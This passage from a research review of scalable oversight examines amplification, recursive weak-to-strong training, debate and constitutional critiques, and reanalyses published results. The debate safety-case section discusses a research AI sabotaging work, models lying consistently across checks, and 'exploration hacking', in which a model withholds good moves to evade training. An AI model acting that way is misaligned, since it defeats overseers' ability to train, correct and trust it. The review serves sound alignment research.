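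His second protocol starts from iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes as building a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions. A human, H, splits a task into subtasks and gives them to copies of a language model, W. Radhakrishnan calls the combined system Amp(H, W). A stronger model, S, then learns to imitate that system's answers, with random noise added to the training labels. The noise should make it harder for S to learn to simulate H and the copies of W, so that it learns something more robust instead.

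OpenAI's results give little support for adding the noise. Students trained on labels with added noise were worse at reproducing the supervisor's labels, especially early on, but finished no more accurate. In a separate test, the team added noise to the labels of a supervisor they had built so that the student could imitate it perfectly. The student's final accuracy was close to the original supervisor's, so the noise had not helped it do better. Noise also doesn't remove a mistake that Amp(H, W) makes consistently. The case for this protocol therefore depends mostly on whether splitting the task improves the labels.

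### Letting each model supervise the next

The procedures described so far all involve people at some stage, but Sang and colleagues expect this to stop working. In the first phase of their plan, models are somewhat better than people, and developers improve human supervision by using AI assistance and pooling several supervisors. In the second phase, models are so far ahead that even people with AI assistance contribute almost nothing.

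At that point Sang and colleagues would hand supervision to the strongest model that developers have already aligned. It labels data for a stronger student, which then supervises the next one, and so on. They call this recursive weak-to-strong generalization. Each supervisor is only one generation behind its student, which matters because in their experiments better labels helped less as the gap between the models grew. The tasks also have to get harder at each step, and should ideally be the hardest that the current strongest model can do.

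The recursive phase was not run. The closest test of it is OpenAI's chain of models, which had two intermediate sizes between the first supervisor and the final student. The chain clearly helped on chess, where students had learned badly from much smaller supervisors, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. A chain can therefore help when the gap between supervisor and student is too wide, but widening gaps were not the main problem on the other tasks. A mistake that one generation fails to correct also becomes training data for the next, and chess scores may not show this.

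### Many checks on one model

Leike also argues for using many methods at once, because a dishonest model would struggle to satisfy all of them. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Developers can treat many alignment techniques as consistency checks on a model's claims.
2. A model that passes every check is either telling the truth or is an incredibly consistent liar.
3. Each added check raises the capability that a model needs in order to lie consistently.
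4. With enough checks, the required capability is beyond that of the best existing models.
5. A model that passes all the checks must then be telling the truth.

Suppose a model answers that a program contains no backdoor. Developers can ask it about each function separately and check whether the answers support the same conclusion. They can ask another copy, which has not seen the first answer, how an intruder might get in. They can also fine-tune a copy on human labels of safe and unsafe code and compare its answer with the original, or look for evidence in the model's internal workings. Leike's eight procedures do not include constitutional feedback, but a similar check here compares a model's behaviour with its own reading of a constitution or another broad directive.

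The second step doesn't account for a model that is honestly mistaken. If the model has a false belief about how the program handles passwords, all its copies may share that belief, and its answers will agree with one another. The third step holds only if a new check tests something that the earlier ones didn't, so checks that fail on the same cases add little. The fourth step compares two quantities that nobody has measured, and each new model raises one of them.

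*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a probabilistic version of a similar idea, in a protocol for a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. The person accepts only if the answer passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were one in five and the checks failed independently, a false claim would pass five checks about three times in 10,000. The limit applies to any false claim, so unlike Leike's second step, it also covers honest mistakes.

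### Four orders of magnitude

Leike also estimated how far beyond human level the combined methods would have to work. He measures this in effective pretraining compute, the computation used to pretrain a model. The target is a model less than about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, or up to about 10,000 times the compute. Such a model could do alignment research and would then work on aligning superintelligence, which he places more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level.

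His sum has three parts. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude. Judging work is easier than producing it, which "should give us at least 1-2". Scalable oversight or some other technique then has to supply the remaining one or two:

$$1 + (1\text{ to }2) + (2\text{ to }1) = 4$$

Some evidence supports the middle figure. In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers could judge answers roughly two to three orders of magnitude above the level at which they could write them.

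Leike calls the total a rough educated guess and says compute is a poor proxy for capability. He also points out that models have a different mix of skills from people. In 2023, GPT-4 could beat anyone at trivia but lost to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperforms alignment researchers at every part of their job will probably be far ahead of them at some parts, and could be more than four orders of magnitude beyond human level.

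The sum also has a problem with overlapping terms. Scalable oversight methods usually rely on judging being easier than producing, and the middle term already includes that advantage. Oversight must add one or two orders of magnitude beyond it for the total to reach four. The estimate shows how developers might divide the work between the methods, but it is weak evidence that the methods would together cover all four orders of magnitude.

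### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Besides debate, the argument needs a restricted setting, evidence that the model has not held back during training, and training that continues after deployment. A model simulates the human judges, so the outline combines debate with AI feedback.

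The setting has two copies of the system. One answers developers' questions and cannot run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. The restrictions should ensure that a small number of bad actions cannot cause serious harm.

Developers train the system with a protocol called prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other assigns a probability to each. The protocol is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. In older forms of debate, a dishonest debater could use such an argument to force a draw.

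A model might also avoid good moves on purpose. If it never tries a strong counterargument that it wants to hide from people, training cannot reinforce that counterargument. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. Their case requires an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model gives up little reward this way, but they don't yet know how to get one. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.

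After deployment, other copies of the system continue to debate its answers and actions, and developers keep retraining it at regular intervals. A separately trained checker debates each finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate.

The argument that this is safe has four claims: (1) training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies, (2) debaters playing those strategies are wrong in at most a small share of cases, (3) retraining keeps that share from growing, and (4) mistakes at that rate cannot add up to a disaster in this setting. To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues treat every mistake as if the system had chosen it to do as much damage as possible.

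They also give a bound on the total harm over *T* decisions:

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T)$$

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* is the delay before retraining, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The first term comes from the delay and grows slowly, while the second grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Ignoring constants, with a delay of 10 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the first term is ten times the second after 10,000 decisions, and the two are equal after a million. So in a long deployment, the accuracy of the debate training matters more than the speed of retraining.

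The second claim is also hard to support. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and asks a judge about each one. They have to assume that this process usually reaches the truth and that small changes in its inputs don't affect its conclusions. Some truths about research may be impossible to defend step by step, since experienced researchers often rely on judgement they can't spell out. The judges may also have systematic biases, which training would preserve.

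Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and would fail where a single mistake could be catastrophic. They suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour or studies of its internals, because several flawed arguments together might make a decent case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how researchers have used alignment safety cases in general. It argues that industries such as aviation use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers tend to write a justification once development is over. The objection applies less to Buhl and colleagues than to some others, because their case specifies how to train the system and what to do after deployment.

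### Which proposals have been tested

Researchers have tested parts of most of these proposals, but often in a simpler form or without the other method in the combination.

| Proposal | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted preferences, then weak-to-strong training (Leike) | Li et al. tested a close relative in which a weak model writes the labels |
| Debate, then weak-to-strong training (Leike) | Sang and colleagues and Lang and colleagues tested the version without a strong judge |
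| Task splitting, then weak-to-strong training (Leike) | None known |
| Weak-to-strong training before or after oversight of the same policy (Leike) | None known |
| Dividing tasks between the methods, or using one to check the other (Leike) | None known |
| Critique-assisted ratings with a confidence filter or loss (Radhakrishnan) | OpenAI tested the filter and the loss, without critiques |
| Imitating an amplified human, with noisy labels (Radhakrishnan) | OpenAI tested the noise, without the amplified human, and found no gain |
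| Each aligned model supervises the next (Sang and colleagues) | OpenAI tested a chain of models, which helped mainly on chess |
| Safety case with debate, exploration guarantees and continued training (Buhl and colleagues) | Not tested as a whole; *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* test debate as a source of reward |

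## Using debate to produce the labels for weak-to-strong training

Two experiments have tested the simpler form of debate followed by weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model judges the debate and its labels are used directly to train the strong student. Sang and colleagues found that debate did not improve the labels, while Lang and colleagues later found that it raised the student's accuracy on all four datasets. The results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the gain Lang and colleagues found came from averaging several weak models that had each read a different debate.

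### An untrained weak model as the judge

Sang and colleagues used SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They turned each question into two items, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The task was to say whether the proposed answer was right, so guessing would score 50%. The weak model was Qwen-1.8B-chat, with 1.8 billion parameters, and the strong model was Qwen-7B, with about four times as many. Unlike OpenAI's weak supervisors, the weak model had not trained on correct labels for the task, because the researchers wanted to measure only how the strong model's help affected the weak model's judgement.

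The experiment had four steps:

1. Two copies of Qwen-7B took opposite sides on a proposed answer, and each wrote an explanation without seeing the other's.
2. Each copy then read its opponent's explanation and revised its own. They did this twice, making three rounds in all.
3. The weak model read the latest explanation from each side and replied "Yes" or "No".
4. Another copy of Qwen-7B, with a two-way classifier in place of its word-predicting layer, trained on 5,000 of these labels, half of each kind.

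The weak model labelled the data after every round, so there are results for shorter debates too. The table also includes a condition in which the strong model helped by writing background knowledge instead of arguing.

| Help given to the weak model | Label accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
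| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |

One round of debate lowered label accuracy by 3.4 points. Later rounds recovered most of that loss, but the weak model never did better with a debate than without one. After three rounds, the difference on a test set of 2,000 items was 18 labels and eight student answers, which is within sampling error.

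The student's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, while the accuracy of its labels changed by more than three. A student trained on labels that were 67.6% correct already scored 82.6%, so it avoided many of its supervisor's mistakes, and a few more or fewer had little effect.

One published failure involves a question about what organic chemistry studies, with "hydrogen" as the proposed answer. One debater defended it by arguing that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms. The other explained that organic chemistry deals with compounds containing carbon. After reading both arguments, the weak model accepted "hydrogen", although it rejected the same answer when it saw only the question. The example doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments, because the model had to reply with a single word after the debate but could write freely without it.

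Sang and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor result. Their debaters were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may not have understood what a debate requires. The arguments also made the prompt too long and complicated for a 1.8-billion-parameter model to handle. Both reasons fit the hydrogen example. Sang and colleagues' suggestion that debate suits subjective questions better than science questions with definite answers is harder to accept. Irving and colleagues designed debate to find true answers, and the clearest successes with human judges, in Khan and colleagues' experiments, came from reading questions with one correct answer.

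### Background knowledge in place of arguments

The same strong model helped much more when it didn't have to argue for a side. For each question, Qwen-7B wrote a passage of relevant background, which the weak model read before judging the answer. Because Qwen-7B was a base model, the researchers prompted it with a few sample passages. The weak model wrote these samples, since they only had to show the format. The weak model's accuracy rose by 7.3 points, with gains in four of the five school subjects and the largest in chemistry. The student's accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

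Qwen-7B therefore had information that would have helped the weak model, but the debates failed to convey it. By design, half of the text in a debate supports a wrong position, and the judge has to work out which half. A small model that can't do this may do worse than with no help, as it did after the first round.

These results include no strong ceiling, so Sang and colleagues could not give a PGR. Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-7B on correct SciQ labels and got 90.0%. If that is the ceiling, the student recovered about 67% of the gap with no help for its supervisor, 65% after three rounds of debate and 77% with background knowledge. These estimates are rough because the two teams used training sets of different sizes.

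The benefit nearly vanished when the researchers put labelled examples in the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. With five examples, the student scored 81.9% using the weak model's unaided labels and 82.1% using the better ones. The gain was slightly larger, from 83.6% to 84.3%, when the prompt also gave a confidence score for each label. The small benefit is unsurprising, because raising label accuracy from 67.6% to 74.9% corrects only about one label in every three five-example prompts.

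Li et al. also had a strong model supply knowledge to a weaker labeller, but in their method a calculation decides which of the strong model's reasoning the labeller reads. The strong model reasons about two candidate answers in the light of 11 principles, such as objectivity and privacy protection, adding one principle at a time. After each addition, the method computes an information score:

$$\text{score} = 1 - H$$

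Here *H* is the entropy, in bits, of the strong model's preference between the two answers. If the strong model is undecided, *H* is 1 and the score is 0. If it prefers one answer with 90% probability, *H* is about 0.47 and the score about 0.53. The weak model reads the longest chain of reasoning that still raised the score, then makes the final decision. The researchers discard the lowest-scoring half of the examples.

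Li et al. leave the decision with the weak model because a strong model that isn't yet aligned might confidently overrule a correct label. Their score weakens that protection somewhat because it measures only how sure the strong model is, so reasoning that makes the model confident in a wrong answer scores as well as reasoning that makes it equally confident in the right one.

Both methods depend on the strong model cooperating. A strong model trying to get a false label could write a false background passage, and no opponent would point this out to the weak model. Qwen-7B had no incentive to mislead, so Sang and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that background works better than debate when the strong model cooperates, but it provides no evidence about an uncooperative model, the case debate is meant for.

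### Weak models trained to read debates

Lang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, changed the part of the design that had failed by training the weak model to use debates before it produced labels. The weak model was Qwen-7B, and Qwen-14B served as both the debaters and the student. They avoided GPT-2 models, which they considered too weak to work with a strong model.

They used four datasets, each converted to yes-or-no judgements: SciQ, BoolQ (questions about a passage), CosmosQA (reading comprehension that needs common sense) and AnthropicHH (people's preferences between an assistant's answers). They sampled up to 20,000 examples from each and split them in half. The procedure then ran as follows:

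1. Two copies of Qwen-14B, assigned opposite sides at random, debated every example in three turns. Debater A argued for its side, debater B argued for the other and listed flaws in A's argument, and A replied.
2. On the first half of the data, they fine-tuned Qwen-7B on correct labels, with the full debate transcript attached to each example.
3. They repeated both steps with new random seeds until they had four weak models, each trained on its own set of debates.
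4. The four models labelled the second half of the data, again with transcripts, and the researchers averaged their predictions. The label was this average probability, so it kept the weak models' uncertainty.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen-14B on the averaged labels.

A weak model trained on thousands of debates with correct labels can learn which kinds of argument tend to accompany the truth, and to ignore the transcript when it isn't useful. People could get similar practice on questions with known answers, but it would help them with questions they can't answer only if the same signs of a good argument applied there.

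The debates were not very sophisticated. In the example Lang and colleagues print, the question is what lifts large masses of scrap iron, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. Debater B falsely claims that the magnetic field isn't strong enough to lift heavy objects. Debater A replies that B's argument is flawed and that electromagnets do lift magnetic materials. Lang and colleagues say this reply convincingly exposes a false claim, but A contradicts B without offering new evidence, so a judge who knew nothing about magnets would have only two conflicting assertions to go on.

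### The size of the gain

The first table below gives the accuracy in each condition and the second gives the PGR, both in percent. Except in the weak-model and strong-ceiling rows, the figures are for Qwen-14B trained on each method's labels. The confidence loss comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper, and the product loss is a variant that multiplies the weak label by the student's prediction.

| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
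|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning, no debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Confidence loss, no debate | 91.4 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 49.5 |
| Product loss, no debate | 91.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 49.2 |
| Consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Market-making | 91.6 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Debate, one weak model | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Debate, four weak models, shared transcript | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
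| Debate, four weak models, different transcripts | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

| PGR by method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, no debate | 44.1 | 51.3 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
| Confidence loss, no debate | 41.2 | 56.4 | 17.4 | 35.0 |
| Product loss, no debate | 47.1 | 53.8 | 26.1 | 20.0 |
| Consultancy | 44.1 | 46.2 | 34.8 | 25.0 |
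| Market-making | 47.1 | 41.0 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
| Debate, one weak model | 50.0 | 56.4 | 39.1 | 35.0 |
| Debate, four weak models, shared transcript | 52.9 | 59.0 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| Debate, four weak models, different transcripts | 76.5 | 69.2 | 56.5 | 70.0 |

The full method did best on every dataset, and the PGR figures make its lead look large. On SciQ the calculation is

$$\frac{92.6 - 90.0}{93.4 - 90.0} = \frac{2.6}{3.4} = 76.5\%$$

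Plain fine-tuning recovered 1.5 of the same 3.4 points, or 44.1%. The rise in PGR from 44.1% to 76.5% therefore corresponds to 1.1 points of accuracy, and a 0.1-point change in the student's score would move the PGR by about three percentage points. On the other datasets, accuracy rose by 0.7 points on BoolQ, 0.6 on CosmosQA and 0.7 on AnthropicHH.

The AnthropicHH figures mean very little. The calculation there is

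$$\frac{50.2 - 48.8}{50.8 - 48.8} = \frac{1.4}{2.0} = 70\%$$

On AnthropicHH, the weak model scored 48.8% after training on correct labels, and Qwen-14B reached only 50.8%, when guessing would score about 50%. Neither model learned to predict people's preferences, so there was no real gap for a student to recover. Guessing with 50% accuracy would give a PGR of 60%, higher than every method in the table except the full one, which scored 60.2%. This is unfortunate because AnthropicHH is the dataset closest to the preference data that companies use to train assistants.

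Lang and colleagues call their improvements significant, but they give no error bars and don't report repeated runs. If their SciQ test set had 2,000 items, like the one Sang and colleagues built, the gain of 1.1 points would be 22 more correct answers, and each score would have a sampling error of about 0.6 points. Random variation between training runs would add to that error. But the full method beat every alternative on all three informative datasets, which would be unlikely if the scores differed only by chance.

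There is also no figure for the accuracy of the debate-assisted labels. PGR compares the student with the weak model that had no debates, so it doesn't show whether the student was more accurate than the labels it trained on. If the four weak models together labelled SciQ with 92.6% accuracy, the student would only have matched its supervisors, and all of the gain would have come from better supervision, with no weak-to-strong generalization. If the labels were 91% accurate, the student would have added 1.6 points. Without that number, the experiment shows that the whole pipeline helps but not how much each method contributes.

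### Where the gain comes from

The rows for debate with one and with four weak models allow the gain over plain fine-tuning to be split into three steps, in points of student accuracy:

| Change | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak model reads a debate | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Four weak models read the same debate | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Each of the four reads a different debate | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
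| Total | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

Reading a single debate added at most 0.2 points. About two-thirds of the total gain came from giving each weak model its own debate. Averaging alone doesn't explain this, because averaging four models that read the same transcript added almost nothing.

One possible explanation is that four debates contain more of the strong model's knowledge than one does, since a debater that overlooks the decisive fact in one run may mention it in another. Another possibility is that models trained on different inputs make different mistakes, which averaging removes. In that case, almost any source of variety would work, and debate would be a compute-intensive way to produce it. For 20,000 examples, the method needs up to 80,000 debates, or 240,000 generated arguments. In another experiment, Sang and colleagues got varied weak models by training each on a different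 sample of the data. Lang and colleagues attribute the effect to "the diversity of generated debate arguments", but they didn't run an ensemble without debates, so their results fit either explanation.

The researchers varied the size of the ensemble on SciQ and AnthropicHH. Performance jumped between three and four members, then stayed about the same up to six. This is odd because the benefit of averaging in each extra member normally shrinks gradually. If the models make independent errors, averaging reduces the variance to a third of a single model's with three members, a quarter with four and a fifth with five. The jump and plateau may therefore be partly noise. The main results use four members, the smallest size after the jump, and the researchers chart only test accuracy. If they chose the size from that chart, the main results are slightly inflated.

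The student's accuracy fell steadily on both datasets as debates went from three turns to six. Lang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen-14B losing track of long transcripts and of its instructions. Sang and colleagues found that labels improved with more rounds, but their weak model read only the latest explanations, so its prompt did not grow during the debate. Debaters trained for the task may also make better use of extra turns, as they did with a weakened judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

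### Consultancy and market-making

Lang and colleagues also replaced debate with consultancy and market-making, two procedures that use a single strong model. In market-making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, the strong model tried to change the weak model's initial answer by arguing against it.

Neither consultancy nor market-making helped overall. Compared with plain fine-tuning, consultancy left the student's accuracy unchanged on SciQ, raised it by 0.1 points on CosmosQA and lowered it by 0.2 points each on BoolQ and AnthropicHH. Market-making raised accuracy by 0.1 points on SciQ, lowered it by 0.4 points on BoolQ and left it unchanged on CosmosQA and AnthropicHH.

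Debate beat consultancy by 1.1 points on SciQ, 0.9 on BoolQ, 0.5 on CosmosQA and 0.9 on AnthropicHH. But the debate results came from an ensemble of four weak models that had each read a different debate, and the paper doesn't say whether consultancy also used an ensemble. If consultancy used a single weak model, the fair comparison is with a single weak model that read a debate, which reduces the leads to 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 points. Debate also ran for three turns, while consultancy and market-making ran for one, so their transcripts contained less argument.

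Consultancy is a weak baseline, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. Market-making has a different problem. The weak model was right about 90% of the time on SciQ, so a debater arguing against its choice would be defending a wrong answer about nine times out of ten. A weak model that trains on these transcripts with correct labels could learn that the argument is usually wrong and give the answer it would have given without help. That would explain why market-making's results were so close to those of plain fine-tuning.

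The alternatives did not include background knowledge, the help that worked best for Sang and colleagues. On SciQ, background knowledge cut the student's error rate from 17.4% to 15.2%, and the ensemble of debate readers cut it from 8.5% to 7.4%, a reduction of about 13% in each case. But the models and starting points were too different to show which method would do better in a direct comparison.

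### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in nearly every part of the design.

| | Sang and colleagues | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Qwen-1.8B-chat, untrained on the task | Qwen-7B, trained on correct labels with debates attached |
| Debaters and student | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B |
| What the weak model reads | Each side's latest explanation | The whole three-turn transcript |
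| Labels | Yes or no, from one model | Probabilities, averaged over four models |
| Weak model's SciQ accuracy without debate | 67.6% | 90.0% |

The two studies got fairly similar results where their conditions were most alike. With one weak model and one debate per question, the student's SciQ accuracy fell by 0.4 points in the earlier study and rose by 0.2 in the later one. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. The difference between the studies therefore comes mostly from using several debates and averaging. Sang and colleagues tried averaging with background knowledge but not with debate.

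Training the weak model probably matters too. When Lang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen-1.8B on correct SciQ labels for a later paper, it scored 83.8%, about 16 points above the untrained chat version in Sang and colleagues' experiment. That difference is far larger than any effect debate had in either study. An untrained model of this size answers science questions much less accurately than it could with training, and it also has to follow an unfamiliar argument.

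Other experiments with untrained model judges also give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about scientific and technological developments, with a range of less capable models as judges. Increasing the size of a panel from three to seven judges did not help, whether the judges voted or discussed the case, and none of the arrangements significantly improved a group's accuracy. Each panel read a single debate, and in the later study four weak models likewise gained almost nothing from a shared transcript.

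Debate did help human judges in the same experiments, raising their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy barely changed with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Since weak models stand in for people in weak-to-strong experiments, tests with small models may understate what debate could do for human labellers. The human result is limited, however, because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

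The same paper summarises earlier research, which found that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. In that setting, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. SciQ debaters have no hidden text, so their only advantage is what they know. Lang and colleagues trained their Qwen-7B judges, but not their Qwen-14B debaters, on correct labels, and they don't report the debaters' accuracy. A trained 7B model may have been nearly as good at these questions as an untrained 14B model, which would help explain why one debate added so little.

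### Wider gaps between the models

Lang and colleagues list the small gap between their models as a limitation. A 7B model supervising a 14B model is a mild version of the problem, and the 7B model's SciQ accuracy was only 3.4 points below the strong ceiling. They suggest repeating the experiment with larger models such as Qwen2-72B. As of October 2026, there is no known direct replication or test of the same method across a wider gap.

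The same three researchers did study wider gaps in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but without debate. They kept Qwen-14B as the student and used GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. Together with the earlier results, this gives a series on SciQ with the same student and the same ceiling of 93.4%:

| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% |
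| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Four Qwen-7B models, each with its own debates | Not reported | 92.6% |

Moving from a 1.8B supervisor to a 7B one added 3.4 points to the student's accuracy, three times as much as adding debates to the 7B supervisors. Debate would have more room to help under the 1.8B supervisor, where the student finished 5.3 points below its ceiling, compared with 1.9 points under the 7B supervisor. The gap was much larger on BoolQ, where a student trained by GPT-2 scored 65.9%, one point above its supervisor and 24 points below its ceiling of 89.9%. GPT-2 probably couldn't follow a debate, but a fine-tuned Qwen-1.8B might, and using it as the judge would also test whether training fixes the problems that Sang and colleagues had with a judge of that size.

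*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the strong student's knowledge differently. A classifier predicts which questions the student can answer, and on those the student trains on its own answers instead of the weak labels. With the 1.8B supervisor, this raised the student's SciQ accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6%. It takes less compute than generating several debates per question, but it gives the student's answers priority over the supervisor's, the arrangement Li et al. consider dangerous.

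### Debates about images

The closest follow-up, *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), had four open vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters each answer questions about images. When two of them gave different answers, they debated for two rounds, each defending its own answer. A text-only judge model, which could not see the image, then chose between the answers using the debaters' arguments and written descriptions of the image. In the consultancy condition, one model defended its own answer to the same judge, whereas the text experiments assigned the consultant a wrong answer half the time.

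On the questions where the models disagreed, the judge was 58.6% to 60.5% accurate with debate and 46.5% to 59.9% accurate with consultancy, depending on which model's disagreements were counted. The gap was largest for the weakest vision model and close to zero for the strongest.

Adhikari and Lapata then extracted the reasoning behind the judge's verdicts and fine-tuned vision models on it, without any correct labels. They tested each model on a benchmark that had contributed nothing to its training:

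| Student | Before training | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 43.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 63.2% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

These are averages over three benchmarks, and debate beat consultancy on each one with both students. The gains of 6.8 and 4.3 points are several times larger than those on the text datasets, and they carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

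But the supervisor was weak only in that it couldn't see the image. It was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, more than four times the size of its students, and its written reasoning may have taught them something that had little to do with who won the debate. The consultancy condition partly controls for this, because the same judge wrote the reasoning there too. It doesn't control for the extra evidence in a debate, where the judge reads descriptions of the image from two models instead of one.

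## AI critiques inside constitutional feedback

A critique is a simpler aid to a supervisor than a debate, because one model points out the flaws in an answer and no model has to defend it. In constitutional feedback, the critic looks for breaches of a written principle. Its critique can enter training at four points, and the evidence that it helps is much stronger for some than for others.

### Four places for a critique

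Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's text messages without the partner finding out. The principle tells the model to prefer answers that respect other people's privacy. The model's answer recommends a monitoring app, explains how to hide its icon, and ends with a warning that secret monitoring may be illegal. A critic objects that the answer explains how to spy on another person and that the warning doesn't change this. Developers could use the critique in any of these ways:

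1. Before a revision. The model reads the critique and rewrites its answer, declining to help with the spying and suggesting how to raise the worry with the partner. Developers fine-tune on the new version.
2. Before a preference label. A feedback model compares the flawed answer with a curt refusal. Without the critique it might be undecided, because the flawed answer is more detailed and includes a warning. After reading the critique it might prefer the refusal with 85% probability, and the reward model learns from that number.
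3. As help to a human rater. A person makes the same comparison. A hurried rater might think the warning was enough, and the critique draws attention to the instructions above it. The rater can still reject the critique.
4. As a reward. The critic grades the answer against the principle, perhaps two out of ten, and reinforcement learning uses the grade directly.

When the critic's grade is the reward, the critic both supplies evidence and acts as the labeller, so its mistakes directly affect training.

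### Whether a revision needs a critique

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique could be left out. They asked models of several sizes to revise their answers to hostile prompts, either directly or after writing a critique. A 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human judgements of harmlessness, then scored the revisions.

With small models, the critiqued revisions generally scored higher. With large models, the paper's text reports no noticeable difference, but the chart's caption describes critiques as "always slightly better". Both descriptions fit a very small gain. The paper's introduction claims that critiques improve harmlessness but doesn't mention model size, which makes the result sound stronger than it was.

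The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Even so, the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The instruction to revise already tells the model to remove harmful content, and a large model can probably identify that content without a critique. Bai and colleagues kept critiques in their main experiments because the critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

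The scores in this test predict what crowdworkers would prefer, and Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end. The researchers also compared only the revisions, and didn't train separate assistants on critiqued and direct revisions.

An earlier OpenAI experiment on summaries had a similar result. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that large models improved their summaries more with a critique than without one, but only when they first wrote several critiques and chose the one they rated most helpful. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best may have worked even better. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision. For harmlessness, by contrast, small models benefited most from critiques, perhaps because an offensive remark is easier to spot than a fact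 missing from a summary.

In later work with small open models, self-critique reduced harm much more in some models than in others. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters after removing their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The two Llama-based models became much less harmful. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little, often because they failed to notice the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often noticed the harm but only added a warning, as in the example about the partner's messages.

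Two features of the design make these results hard to interpret. First, the revision prompt told the model to refuse politely if the question was harmful, and every question was. A model could therefore have succeeded by following that instruction and ignoring its critique, and there was no condition without critiques to check this. Second, removing the refusals damaged some models more than others. Qwen-2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while the Llama models lost less than a point. The differences between models may therefore reflect that damage more than how well each type of model can criticise itself.

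*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied the full method to Llama 3-8B. Harmlessness improved by 40%, but helpfulness fell by 9% and the model showed signs of collapse, in which a model's output gets worse because it trains on its own flawed text. The paper recommends that a more advanced model check the revisions before training. This might work for a small model, but developers of the most capable model have no stronger one to do the checking.

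### Reasoning before a label and grades as rewards

In the reinforcement learning stage, Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason step by step before giving its preference label, which is close to having it write a critique first. Accuracy on their test comparisons rose a little further when they averaged the probabilities from five separate pieces of reasoning.

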